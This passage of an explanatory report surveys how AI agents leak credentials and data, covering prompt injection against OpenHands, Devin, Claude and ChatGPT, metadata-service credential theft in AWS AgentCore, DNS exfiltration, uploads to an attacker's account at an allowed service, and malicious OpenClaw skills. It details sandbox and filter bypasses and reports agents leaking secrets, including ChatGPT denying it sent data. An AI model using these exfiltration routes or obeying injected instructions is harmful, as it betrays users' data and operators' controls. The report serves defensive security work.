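Rehberger reported the OpenHands problems on 13 March 2025. He later complained in public that nobody was reviewing security reports. All Hands AI then confirmed that someone would look at them, but his inquiries in June and July went unanswered. He published the token theft on 9 August and received a response the same day.

Five days later OpenHands published its own account, *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* (Brennan, 2025), which showed the agent refusing to run a suspicious script or send away a GitHub token. Brennan called this a "soft block", because it depends on the model's behaviour, and acknowledged that the sandbox may contain secrets an attacker could take. The planned changes included lists of permitted and forbidden websites, a prompt injection detector and a log of the agent's actions. OpenHands already had a security analyser,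 built with Invariant Labs, that used a language model to check the agent's actions for danger, but Brennan said such checks could double the cost of running an agent.

Brennan also wrote that OpenHands had not yet been attacked in practice, because an attacker would have to get a user to point the agent at a compromised page or project. That may have been true of OpenHands in 2025, but it offers little reassurance because coding agents often look things up on their own, and Rehberger found that many of them readily follow links.

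Cognition acknowledged his report of 6 April within days, then left his questions about fixes unanswered for more than 120 days. He had recommended blocking outbound connections by default and requiring approval for sensitive actions through a channel the model does not control.

Cognition has since changed how Devin handles secrets, though it has not linked the change to Rehberger's work. Its earlier instructions, *Session-Specific Secrets*, told users to read their secrets from environment variables. According to the current version, *Secrets & Site Cookies*, Devin gives each secret only to the commands and tools that need it and does not export it to every shell. A hostile package installer should therefore no longer inherit a database password it does not need. The change does less against prompt injection, because Devin still decides which commands need a secret and an attacker can try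 to influence that decision. Users can require approval each time Devin uses a secret, but this setting is off by default.

Cognition's secret store now also accepts site cookies and the seeds that generate one-time login codes. If a user stores both the password and the seed for an account, Devin can log in without the user's help, and so can anyone else who obtains both. Cognition recommends creating separate accounts for Devin and advises against giving it codes for personal accounts.

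### Temporary credentials from a metadata service

Cloud providers let operators avoid keeping long-lived keys in files. The operator gives a machine a role, a named set of permissions such as reading one storage area. Software on the machine then gets credentials for that role from a metadata service at an internal web address. The credentials expire after a limited time and the software requests new ones, so nobody has to replace them by hand.

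A basic metadata service responds to any program on the machine that sends a valid request. It does not check whether the program is authorised to run there, so an attacker's code gets the same credentials as the software the operator installed.

AWS uses this arrangement in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AgentCore's code interpreter runs in a Firecracker micro-VM. Customers can use a ready-made interpreter with the most restrictive settings, or create their own and choose its role and network access. In "sandbox" mode the interpreter cannot open ordinary connections to the public internet, but it can use S3, Amazon's file storage.

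*AWS AgentCore*, by the security company Sonrai, explains that anyone allowed to run code in a custom interpreter can in effect use the interpreter's role, even if their own permissions are narrower. In the follow-up, *Sandboxed to Compromised*, the researcher reasoned that code in the sandbox could not use S3 unless the role's credentials were available somewhere inside it.

His first requests to the metadata service failed because AgentCore rejected any submitted code that contained the service's address or part of its path. But the filter only checked the code's text, so a program could get past it by assembling the address while it ran. After he rewrote the code without the forbidden strings, the service returned the credentials.

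The interpreter returned the credentials in its normal output, so the sandbox's lack of internet access did not protect them (other researchers also got data out of this sandbox through DNS). Sonrai then used the credentials on an outside computer to reach AWS services that the sandbox had blocked. The network restriction applied only inside the sandbox, so a thief elsewhere could use all of the role's permissions until the credentials expired.

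In Sonrai's test, the attacker already had permission to run code in the interpreter. Code that arrived through prompt injection or a malicious package could request the same credentials, but the attacker would still need a way to receive them. The agent could provide that, since it reads the interpreter's output and may have other tools that can send it on.

AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for giving the role suitable permissions. But it published new guidance, *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials" in every network mode. The guidance recommends giving the role only the permissions the task needs, and never more than the people who can run the code already have.

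BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* later found the same exposure in four parts of the platform, including the browser. It also gives the simplest remedy, which is to create the code interpreter or browser without a role when the task does not need AWS, so that the metadata service has no role credentials to return. The parts that run the agents themselves must have a role, so the operator can only narrow that role's permissions.

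Theft of this kind is hard to spot afterwards. AWS's standard activity log does not record when code runs in the interpreter unless the customer turns that on. The log does record some later uses of the stolen credentials, but Sonrai points out that it attributes them to the interpreter, whose legitimate work may look much the same.

### Sharing a container with the controlling program

An agent has at least two parts. An orchestrator calls the model, keeps the records and decides which tool to run, and a worker carries out the commands. The orchestrator needs the model provider's key, which the worker usually does not need but can read if both run in the same container.

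In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined this in 12 popular open-source agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They used the agents' default settings but turned on any optional sandbox or other safeguard. Their attacker controlled only the system the agent was testing.

To get code running on the worker, they placed a program on that system that the agent seemed to need to make progress. The program did useful work but had a hidden weakness that gave the attacker control. They tried three such programs on reconstructions of ten of the agents, using six leading models, and succeeded in 97.8% of 180 runs. In the few failures, the model declined to begin the penetration test. The lure contained no explicit prompt injection, so a filter looking for planted instructions would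 have found nothing.

The attacker could then reach secrets in 11 of the 12 agents. The researchers found no reliable method for the twelfth, Strix. Pasquini and colleagues write that "many" of the agents kept the orchestrator and worker in the same container, but they do not give a number. In those agents, an attacker who controlled the worker could read the model provider's key.

RedAmon, another of the 12, had put the two parts in separate containers, but this did little good because both had the same internal key and were on the same network. Its web application accepted that key in place of a user's login, and two of its services, for conversation history and stored credentials, did not check whose records a request was for. An attacker on the worker could therefore read every user's past sessions, including the systems they had tested and any passwords they had typed into the chat.

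PentestGPT had a similar weakness. It kept the login and settings of Claude Code, its orchestrator, on a volume so that they survived a restart. The worker could write to that volume, so an attacker could change the settings and have their own code run the next time the orchestrator started. Anthropic's instructions for development containers recommend a persistent volume for the same reason.

Pasquini and colleagues propose treating everything in the worker's container as public. The orchestrator would keep the keys and make any request that needs one, much as a credential broker does. The team also reached the host in some way with 10 of the 12 agents, but that result probably applies less well to other products, because three of the agents had no sandbox and penetration-testing tools often need network privileges that ordinary programming does not. Agents in other fields can also have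 keys stored beside the worker. Anthropic's demonstration of computer use, for example, ran everything in one container, with the API key in an environment variable.

### Leaks without an attacker

Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that agents can also expose sensitive information while carrying out harmless requests, whereas much earlier research concentrated on attacks.

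*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article, describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the variables on the computer instead and leaked live credentials, including passwords for production systems and tokens for human-resources systems. It also read entire configuration files repeatedly over ten sessions. The data appears to have come from AI Scout, a product of the network-security company NordLayer, which has a commercial interest in the problem. The account also relies partly on the assistant's admission, and models do not always describe their actions accurately.

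The mechanism is still plausible. The assistant needed one setting, and printing everything was a quick way to find it. Whatever a command prints enters the model's context, and usually also goes to the model provider and into the saved transcript. The agent may later copy it into a file or a comment. An assistant in a container would make the same mistake with the container's variables.

Approval prompts have also caused leaks. Brennan had observed that engineers often choose "don't ask again" to save time. When a user does this in Claude Code, it saves the approved command, including any password in it, to a settings file. Some developers then publish that file with the rest of their project. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public GitHub repositories. InfoQ's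 *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that Apiiro also found secrets in stored chat transcripts and in the projects' version history. Deleting the settings file leaves the old version in that history, so the developer also has to change the password.

People also write secrets into the instruction files that tell an agent how a project works. Radware's *The New .env* reports hundreds of public projects with a live password or key in such a file. These include keys for Google and OpenAI models and for databases holding real data.

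Accidental leaks and attacks both start from readable keys, but some defences work better against accidents. A scanner that searches for text that looks like a key has a good chance of catching a key that a developer is about to publish, because nobody has disguised it. The same approach fails easily when someone has disguised the key, as the masking in OpenHands shows. An allowlist may be little help against these accidents, since a developer who publishes code on GitHub has to allow connections to GitHub.

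### A long-lived token and a one-hour token

Limiting what a token can open and how long it lasts reduces the damage from both kinds of leak. Suppose a developer has 40 private repositories and gives an agent a token that opens all of them and never expires. Sonar cites a 2025 Verizon report in which the median time to deal with a secret leaked in a public repository was 94 days. A thief with this token could use all 40 repositories for that long. If the token instead opened one repository and expired after an hour, the thief could use that repository for at most an hour.

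That ratio exaggerates the benefit, because a thief can copy most repositories within minutes and gains little from the remaining hours. The limit on repositories does more to keep code secret, since it blocks access to the other 39 from the start. The time limit matters more for later misuse, such as reading new code each week or changing it months afterwards. The 94-day figure may also be too low for tokens stolen from a container, because copying one there leaves no public trace.

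As with short browser sessions, the time limit doesn't help while hostile code remains in the container, because the code can take each new token as it arrives. That code would still have access to only one repository. Where the task allows, making the token read-only also prevents the code from using it to change the project, which neither limit does. A malicious change made during the first hour would otherwise remain after the token expired.

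## Late 2025 to 2026: restricted networks and how data still left

Narrow, short-lived tokens limit what a thief can do with a stolen secret, while network restrictions are meant to stop the secret from leaving at all. The assumption is that a container's contents are safe if it cannot reach the attacker, even when the attacker's code is already running inside it. Willison (2026) considers outbound communication by far the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to restrict without making a system much less useful.

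A network rule also works when the model fails to detect an attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of it read like ordinary setup instructions, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's detection tools look for actions the user did not request, but in this case the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the theft, by blocking the upload or keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

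Isolating a container prevents exfiltration if it really has no path to the attacker, but between late 2025 and the end of 2026, researchers repeatedly found paths out of environments that their makers had described as closed or restricted.

### No network, a proxy or an allowlist

The strictest control is to give the container no network connection, so code inside can only return its output to the program that started it. OpenAI chose this design for the code interpreter in 2023, and it suits calculations on files the user has already uploaded.

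A less strict design sends all outgoing traffic through a proxy, a program outside the agent's control that allows or blocks each connection. The proxy can usually read the name of the site but not what the agent sends there, because web traffic is encrypted. To inspect the contents, it has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again before passing it on.

The proxy normally uses an allowlist. Vercel, a cloud company, offers one in Vercel Sandbox, which runs untrusted code in Firecracker micro-VMs. The sandbox has unrestricted internet access by default, but developers can instead list the domains it may contact, or choose a mode that Vercel says denies all outbound access, including name lookups. They can also change the rules while the sandbox is running. Vercel suggests opening the network to install libraries and closing it before untrusted code runs.

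That sequence works best if the secrets are added to the sandbox after the network closes, because while the network is open, a malicious library could steal anything already there.

Some network rules cover less than their users might expect. Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system, instead of a container, to restrict shell commands on the developer's own machine. According to Anthropic's current instructions, the sandbox is off by default, and its list of permitted domains does not limit Claude's separate tool for fetching web pages. Local tool servers also run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the user has changed a setting. Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine so that one boundary covers every tool.

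### Faults in the filter

A proxy can also fail to enforce its rules. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two faults in Claude Code's sandbox. In the first, the software treated the strictest setting, which was meant to block all outgoing traffic, as permission to connect anywhere. Anthropic fixed this on 26 November 2025, about five weeks after the sandbox's general release.

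Aonan Guan, who had earlier shown that a pull request could make Anthropic's code reviewer post its own key, reported the second fault. The filter and the operating system interpreted certain malformed site names differently, so an attacker could write a name that the filter accepted as part of a permitted domain but that made the operating system connect to the attacker's server. Anthropic said its team had already found the problem and shipped a fix on 31 March 2026, three days before Guan's report.

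Guan complained that users had received no warning. The official vulnerability record for the first fault named a software library most of them had never heard of, so a team using the sandbox that autumn could not easily learn that the sandbox had been open. Both faults were ordinary programming errors with simple fixes. An operator can catch the first kind by trying to connect to a forbidden site from inside the sandbox, but that test would have missed the second if it used a normal site name.

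### Name lookups

Other leaks used the domain name system (DNS), which many operators leave on when they block everything else. DNS translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use to find each other. Before contacting a website, a program sends the site's name to a server called a resolver, which the network operator usually provides. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it queries the name server responsible for that domain.

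The owner of a domain chooses the name server that answers lookups for every name under it. If an attacker owns example.com and a program looks up "blue.example.com", the resolver forwards the query to the attacker's name server, where the attacker can read the word "blue". The name does not need to belong to a real website, so the program can replace "blue" with an encoded piece of a stolen file and send the rest in further lookups. The attacker can send instructions back in the answers.

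In this exchange, the container connects only to its own resolver, which is working normally, and never to the attacker's computer. A firewall that blocks web connections but permits lookups therefore doesn't stop the leak.

Attackers used DNS requests to get data out of company networks long before AI agents existed. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes an early case involving an agent. Injected instructions could make Claude Code leak API keys from a developer's machine through DNS requests, without the developer's approval. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability in early June 2025.

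### The leak from ChatGPT's container

The security company Check Point found the same weakness in ChatGPT's code interpreter (*ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel*, 2026). The container blocked direct connections but still resolved domain names. An attack could begin if a user pasted a malicious prompt, perhaps one advertised online as a way to unlock paid features. ChatGPT could then send the attacker a summary of each later message in the conversation.

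The creator of a custom GPT could build the instructions into it, so that a user only had to open the GPT and start typing. Check Point demonstrated this with a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms. The GPT returned an assessment, which the researchers' server also received, along with the patient's name. When the user asked whether ChatGPT had sent the data anywhere, it replied that it had not.

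When a custom GPT makes a legitimate transfer of data to an outside service, ChatGPT shows the user the destination and the data, and asks for permission. The lookups did not trigger this request. According to Check Point Research, the model operated on the assumption that the container could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer.

The researchers also used the return path to run commands in the container. The results went to their server without passing through the chat, so the model's safety checks did not apply. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem. OpenAI finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, more than a month before Check Point published its findings.

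### How much a lookup can carry

DNS limits a full name to about 253 characters, divided by dots into parts of at most 63 characters. The attacker has to encode the data in characters that DNS accepts, and a common encoding uses four characters for every three bytes. The domain itself and a sequence number take up some of the name, leaving about 190 characters, enough for about 140 bytes of data per lookup.

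At that rate, a 2 kB token takes about 15 lookups (2,000 ÷ 140), and a 50 MB mailbox takes about 360,000. The times below assume ten lookups a second.

| Stolen data | Size | Lookups | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | 2 kB | 15 | 1.5 seconds |
| Document | 500 kB | 3,600 | 6 minutes |
| Mailbox | 50 MB | 360,000 | 10 hours |

BeyondTrust's demonstration used a less efficient design. It put at most 60 encoded characters (45 bytes of data) in each lookup, so the same mailbox would take about 1.1 million lookups.

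Fisher (2026), in *Popular AI Sandbox Has a Backdoor*, recommends detecting this by monitoring the number of lookups and flagging names that look random. A mailbox sent this way should stand out, but a token sent in fifteen lookups could easily go unnoticed among the names a program normally looks up. The token may also be more useful to an attacker than the mailbox, because it can open the whole account from elsewhere.

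The size limit also protects large collections less than the table suggests, because an agent can choose what to send. In the medical demonstration, the attacker received the important conclusions but not the whole file. An agent that has read 50 MB of mail could send one contract price or a password reset link in a few lookups.

Fisher also recommends restricting the resolver to a short list of domains. This blocks small leaks as well as large ones, because the query never reaches the attacker's name server. It works as long as the attacker does not control a name under a permitted domain.

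### AWS's changing response

BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) shows that code running in this mode could exchange data with an outside server through DNS lookups. AWS had advertised the mode as offering "complete isolation with no external access". The researchers placed instructions in a spreadsheet. An agent that read it could then write and run code that contacted their server through DNS lookups and waited for commands. Sonrai had earlier extracted the credentials of the interpreter's role.

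The interpreter's role determined how much data the researchers could take. They used it to list and read files in S3, then sent the contents out the same way. Their test data included customer records and API keys. AWS's starter kit for AgentCore supplied a default role that could read every S3 storage area and every secrets-service password in the customer's account.

BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it within days. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by 17 November, citing "other factors". On 23 December it told BeyondTrust that it would change the description of sandbox mode instead of fixing the problem. In a public statement, AWS said its services were operating as expected and that the sandbox needed name lookups to reach S3. Customers who wanted complete isolation could use a different mode, which required configuring a private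 network.

BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. On 15 April AWS blocked the leak in sandbox mode after all, and BeyondTrust confirmed that data could no longer leave through DNS. The fix suggests that the sandbox could support S3 without resolving every name on the internet. By then, customers had been exposed for more than seven months after the first report, and AWS had not told BeyondTrust until December that it would correct the description.

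### The attacker's account at a permitted service

An allowlist limits which services an agent can send data to, but usually not whose account receives it. If an attacker has an account at an allowed service, the agent can send the data to that account without contacting a blocked site.

Anthropic added network access to Claude's code interpreter in 2025. The default setting, "Package managers only", let Claude reach a short list of sites for installing software. The first entry on the list was Anthropic's API. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger noticed that the API also accepts file uploads and stores each file in the account whose API key is sent with the request.

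Rehberger therefore hid instructions and a key for his own account in a document. When a user asked Claude to summarise the document, Claude saved the user's latest conversation to a file and uploaded the file to Rehberger's account. Claude often refused, mainly because a key in the document looked suspicious, but Rehberger eventually found a version that worked reliably.

Each upload could carry up to 30 MB, so an attacker could send out the mailbox in two uploads instead of 360,000 lookups. At the proxy, the uploads would look like ordinary encrypted traffic to Anthropic.

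Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as a model safety issue outside the scope of its security programme. On 30 October it said that closing the report had been a mistake and that such reports were in scope. Anthropic had already warned in its instructions that Claude could send data to malicious third parties, and had told users to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. Rehberger wanted the sandbox itself to ensure that Claude could communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

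The weakness remained in January 2026, when Anthropic launched Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Two days after the launch, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same theft. The user had given Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a file containing instructions too small and pale to see. Without asking for approval, Cowork sent a loan estimate containing partial Social Security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account.

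That demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Opus 4.5, a larger model with better resistance to prompt injection, also uploaded customer records to an attacker's account in a separate test. Neither attack required escaping the virtual machine.

### Anthropic's fix

Anthropic first stressed users' responsibility to monitor Cowork, then confirmed that it would update the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. It later added a proxy inside the machine that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes on a request only if it carries the token issued to the current session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic put this check inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot tell a request from Cowork apart from one sent by any other customer's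 program.

Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because permission to contact a site is permission to use every function the site offers. It also observes that the established isolation software, including gVisor and the hypervisor, held up, but the proxy Anthropic had built itself failed.

The same approach could work for other services, but an operator would need to know how each one identifies accounts and which functions can store data. Anthropic had the advantage of running the service at the other end of the connection. The job is easier when a service gives each customer's storage its own address. Vercel's rules, for instance, can permit a single S3 bucket instead of all of S3.

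### Other permitted destinations

Willison has collected similar failures in other products. Google's programming tool Antigravity gave its agent a browser that could visit only listed sites, but the default list included a service that lets anyone record incoming web requests. In PromptArmor's test, instructions on a web page made the agent collect AWS credentials and send them to that service, which the restriction allowed.

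In two other cases, the list controlled which images an application could load. The email program Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a request to that domain could submit a form. An injected instruction caused Superhuman to send the contents of dozens of emails to an attacker's form this way. Salesforce's list still contained an expired domain, so researchers registered it and showed that an injected instruction could cause sales contacts' email addresses to be sent there.

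The NemoClaw sandbox limits which programs can use each site, but a permitted program can still send data it shouldn't, according to Lasso Security.

Even a tool that only reads web pages can send information out through the addresses it requests. Anthropic designed its web fetch tool to open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared in a page it had already fetched. The tool would not open addresses that Claude had composed, which prevented Claude from adding private data to the end of an address.

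In July 2026 Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul had got round the rule with a website whose links represented letters of the alphabet. Instructions on the site led Claude to spell out facts about the user by following links in order, and the site's owner could read them from the sequence of page requests. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the leak by removing the tool's ability to follow links found in pages it had fetched, which also made it harder for Claude to explore a website.

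### Permitted servers that pass data on

An attacker may not need an account at a permitted service if they can get a server there to contact someone else. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security start-up AIR found such a route out of Vercel Sandbox in October 2026.

The route uses digital certificates, the files that computers exchange to prove their identity. A certificate can include web addresses where a computer checking it can look up more information, such as whether the issuer has withdrawn it. A server that follows one of these addresses sends a request to a destination chosen by whoever wrote the certificate.

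In AIR's demonstration, code in the sandbox presented a specially made certificate to a server on the allowlist. While checking the certificate, that server passed the information to another server controlled by the researchers. The sandbox had contacted only the permitted server, so its firewall had no forbidden connection to block.

Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, said the leak was very hard to fix and that Vercel needed time because it was not yet clear how to do it. Smalley's report of 13 October gives no date for a fix. AIR had found no sign of attacks using the flaw but could not rule them out.

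This is hard to prevent because the risky request comes from a server that may belong to neither Vercel nor its customer. Vercel could try to inspect or restrict the certificates that leave the sandbox, but some legitimate services require a program to present one. If a customer permits fewer servers, fewer could pass data on. Blocking every destination should remove the route, but it also leaves the sandbox without network access.

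Vercel had argued that strong isolation of the computer was not enough. Its *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains that Vercel's firewall applies the allowlist to DNS lookups as well as connections, which prevents the kind of leak found at OpenAI and AWS. When it announced a $1 million prize for breaking the sandbox, Vercel wrote that agents "only need one network path the security model failed to account for". AIR found such a path in a product that already filtered DNS.

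### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that applies stricter network limits across ChatGPT for people at higher risk of attack. It began offering the setting to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, the mode switches off tools an attacker could use to extract data. The limits are fixed rules, so they do not depend on a model detecting dangerous requests.

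In Lockdown Mode, for example, ChatGPT browses only copies of web pages that OpenAI already holds. Reading a copy sends no request to the page's owner, so a site like Paul's would receive no sequence of letters. The copy can still contain hostile instructions, and Lockdown Mode does not stop ChatGPT from following them. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, OpenAI said that data could still leave through connected apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques.

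Check Point soon found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a flaw in the feature that displays a preview when ChatGPT writes a web page. The preview runs in a restricted frame that is supposed to block access to the user's data and to outside sites. ChatGPT blocked direct attempts to open a new window, but a page could still open one indirectly. The new window didn't have the frame's restrictions and could send chat data to an attacker.

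An attacker could deliver the malicious page through a prompt, a custom GPT or a shared chat. The theft required no click in the desktop application. The attacker could also fill the new window with a fake update notice and persuade the user to install malware. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and Check Point published its findings in November.

The preview ran in the ChatGPT application on the user's device, not in a container, so no firewall around the code interpreter could have stopped this leak. Rehberger had stolen a GitHub token from OpenHands in a similar way, when the chat window loaded an image from his server. In both cases, the application already had the data from a conversation and made the outside request itself.

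A week before Check Point's disclosure, Parameter Labs described a separate flaw in the same preview feature. If a user opened a malicious shared conversation and clicked the preview, the attacker's code could act within the user's ChatGPT account. Lockdown Mode would still have left an attacker who had not found these flaws with fewer ways to remove data.

### What the rules stop and what they cost

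A complete network block, including name lookups, prevents code in the container from sending data directly to anyone. With no permitted services, the code cannot send data to an attacker's account at one or through a permitted server that passes it on. Data can still leave in the output that the container must return to be useful. The agent or the application can leak that output afterwards, and a user can carry an altered document out by downloading it, as in Park's attack on ChatGPT.

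A working allowlist stops malware that connects directly to its author's server. It would have blocked the connection made by the program in Rehberger's test of Anthropic's computer use. Against a more careful attacker, an allowlist only reduces the number of ways to send data out. Each entry needs checking for file uploads, public forms and other ways to store data, and a site that seems safe today may add one later. Limiting DNS lookups makes bulk theft by that route slow and visible, but a handful of permitted lookups can be enough to send out a key.

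How much network restrictions limit an agent depends on its task. A person who wants an agent to analyse one uploaded spreadsheet loses little by disconnecting the container, provided the necessary libraries are already installed. A coding agent needs package servers and usually GitHub, where an attacker can also have an account. An agent that researches suppliers across the web cannot do its job if it can reach only a short list of sites.

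OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* removes or limits many ChatGPT features to reduce the risk of data theft. It disables agent mode and deep research, which handles longer investigations. ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary replies and cannot download files for analysis, though users can still upload their own. Search results may be out of date or missing. OpenAI says most users do not need the setting. Willison concludes that ChatGPT's normal settings do not reliably stop a determined attempt at data theft.

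Cutting off network access partway through a task can preserve some of the abilities that a permanent block removes. The agent can download libraries and public reference material first, then lose its connection before it receives private files. A malicious library would still run, but it could not send those files out directly. If the agent later needs another library or a current web page, the operator has to remove the private files before reconnecting, fetch the material separately, or accept that the agent will have both the data and a way to send it.

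## Spring 2026: personal assistants such as OpenClaw inside containers

Disconnecting an agent before it receives private files works for a task that ends, but a personal assistant that runs all day has to stay connected to read mail as it arrives and answer messages from its owner's phone. It therefore by design meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. The best-known example in early 2026 was OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot and Moltbot), an open-source assistant that people run on their own computer or server.

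### What the assistant holds

OpenClaw can run shell commands, read and write files, browse the web, send messages and remember facts between conversations. Its owner usually gives it instructions through a chat app such as Telegram and connects whatever accounts it needs. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises users to assume that anything in the program's folder may contain secrets or private data. The settings file may hold access tokens. The folder also holds WhatsApp login credentials, language model keys and transcripts of past sessions, which can include private messages, file contents and any password the user has pasted into the chat.

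In early 2026 OpenClaw stored its tokens and keys in unencrypted files, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Newer versions keep the model keys in a database. The change probably gives little protection against hostile code running under the same account, as with a browser's encrypted cookies. Users can replace the keys in their settings with references to secrets stored elsewhere, but OpenClaw warns that the agent can still read any plaintext copy left on the disk.

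Other files matter because they control what the assistant does. SOUL.md is a text file of standing instructions that OpenClaw follows in every session. OpenClaw also runs scheduled jobs without a request from the user. An attacker who can change SOUL.md or these jobs can influence the assistant long after the break-in.

OpenClaw recommends that a company whose staff share one assistant run it on a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with its own accounts and browser profile. It also advises against signing that machine in to anyone's personal accounts or password manager. This is good advice for a company, but someone who wants help with their own mail has to connect their own mail account.

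### ClawHavoc

Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are folders of written instructions for the agent, often with scripts for it to run. They can get skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills there, and criminals soon began doing so.

*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven attackers uploaded 386 more, 354 of them from a single account. Koi Security (2026) disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov had checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, with help from his own OpenClaw assistant, and found 341 malicious ones. He attributed 335 of those to one campaign.

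Later counts were higher. Koi had found 824 malicious skills by 16 February, when the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Antiy had counted at least 1,184 from 12 accounts by 5 February, but its total includes skills that the operators had since removed from ClawHub. One account had published 677 of them. VirusTotal (2026), a service that scans files for malware, separately analysed 314 skills from that account and judged them all malicious.

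Most of the skills had professional-looking documentation that described something useful, such as a cryptocurrency tracker or a video summariser, but told the user to install another program first. That program was a trojan that could record keystrokes on Windows, and on a Mac it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month.

Atomic Stealer takes passwords from the Mac's keychain and the cookies and saved passwords of all the main browsers. It also copies Telegram sessions, keys for logging in to other machines, files from the desktop and documents folders, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Antiy found that it shows a fake prompt to capture the user's system password, which it uses to gain greater access to the computer.

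The number of people who lost data is unknown. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, attributes almost 7,000 downloads to the most active account, and Antiy counted 14,285 downloads of 60 skills from another account. But *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) reports that the attackers inflated their download figures to make the skills look popular. A download also doesn't prove that the user installed the extra program.

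A container around the agent's tools would not have protected most of these victims, because they ran the malware themselves on their own computers. A few skills did attack through the agent. Two contained a working search tool for a betting market, with a hidden line of code that gave the attacker remote control when someone used the tool. Another, disguised as a weather tool, read the file where the assistant kept its keys for paid AI services and sent the contents to a website that records incoming requests.

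ClawHub's operators removed most of the malicious skills by hand. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a way for users to report skills, and the marketplace now hides any skill that three or more users have reported. Antiy called this necessary but far from sufficient, since it relies on users to notice the problem. Trend Micro found that the code of some removed skills remained in ClawHub's GitHub repository and that copies were available on other skill sites.

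A similar campaign in July 2026 was larger. Li and colleagues report that a malicious skill on another marketplace was installed more than 1.7 million times and collected cloud credentials and other keys from developers' machines. The hosting platforms removed it within 12 hours of learning about it, but they could not withdraw it from people who had already installed it, because a skill is a folder that users copy to their own machines.

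### OpenClaw's own container

OpenClaw can run its tools in a container, but OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* says this is off by default. When a user turns it on, the main program stays on the host, and only the tools that run commands or handle files move into the container. By default, the container has no network connection and uses a separate working folder instead of the assistant's own. Commands inside it do not inherit the host's environment variables. OpenClaw calls this "not a perfect security boundary" but says it limits access to files and processes.

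These defaults would probably have stopped the fake weather tool. Its script could not have read the key file, which stays on the host, or sent anything to the attacker's website. The defaults also hinder ordinary work, since a container without network access cannot install software. Users can reconnect it, give it access to more of the host's folders, or allow chosen commands to run outside it, but each change removes some of the protection.

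Even with the defaults in place, the main program and the tools that run beside it on the host still have network access. In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) examine what this means for a realistic user. MATRA is a method for estimating the risks of a particular agent by tracing how an attacker could cause each kind of harm. In their example, a developer who runs an online booking service alone gives OpenClaw instructions through Telegram, lets it answer customer support email, and has it query the live customer database.

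In the scenario examined most closely, a customer sends a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment. OpenClaw reads the attachment, looks up other customers' personal details and sends them out. The attack succeeds only if the instructions take control of the agent and the data gets out.

Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of each step as low, moderate or high, based on the attacker's easiest method. They give the whole attack the rating of its less likely step. They then score likelihood and impact from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and multiply the two to get a risk score between 1 and 9. The impact here is high because the law protects customers' personal data. Without a container, both steps are highly likely, so the risk is 3 × 3 = 9.

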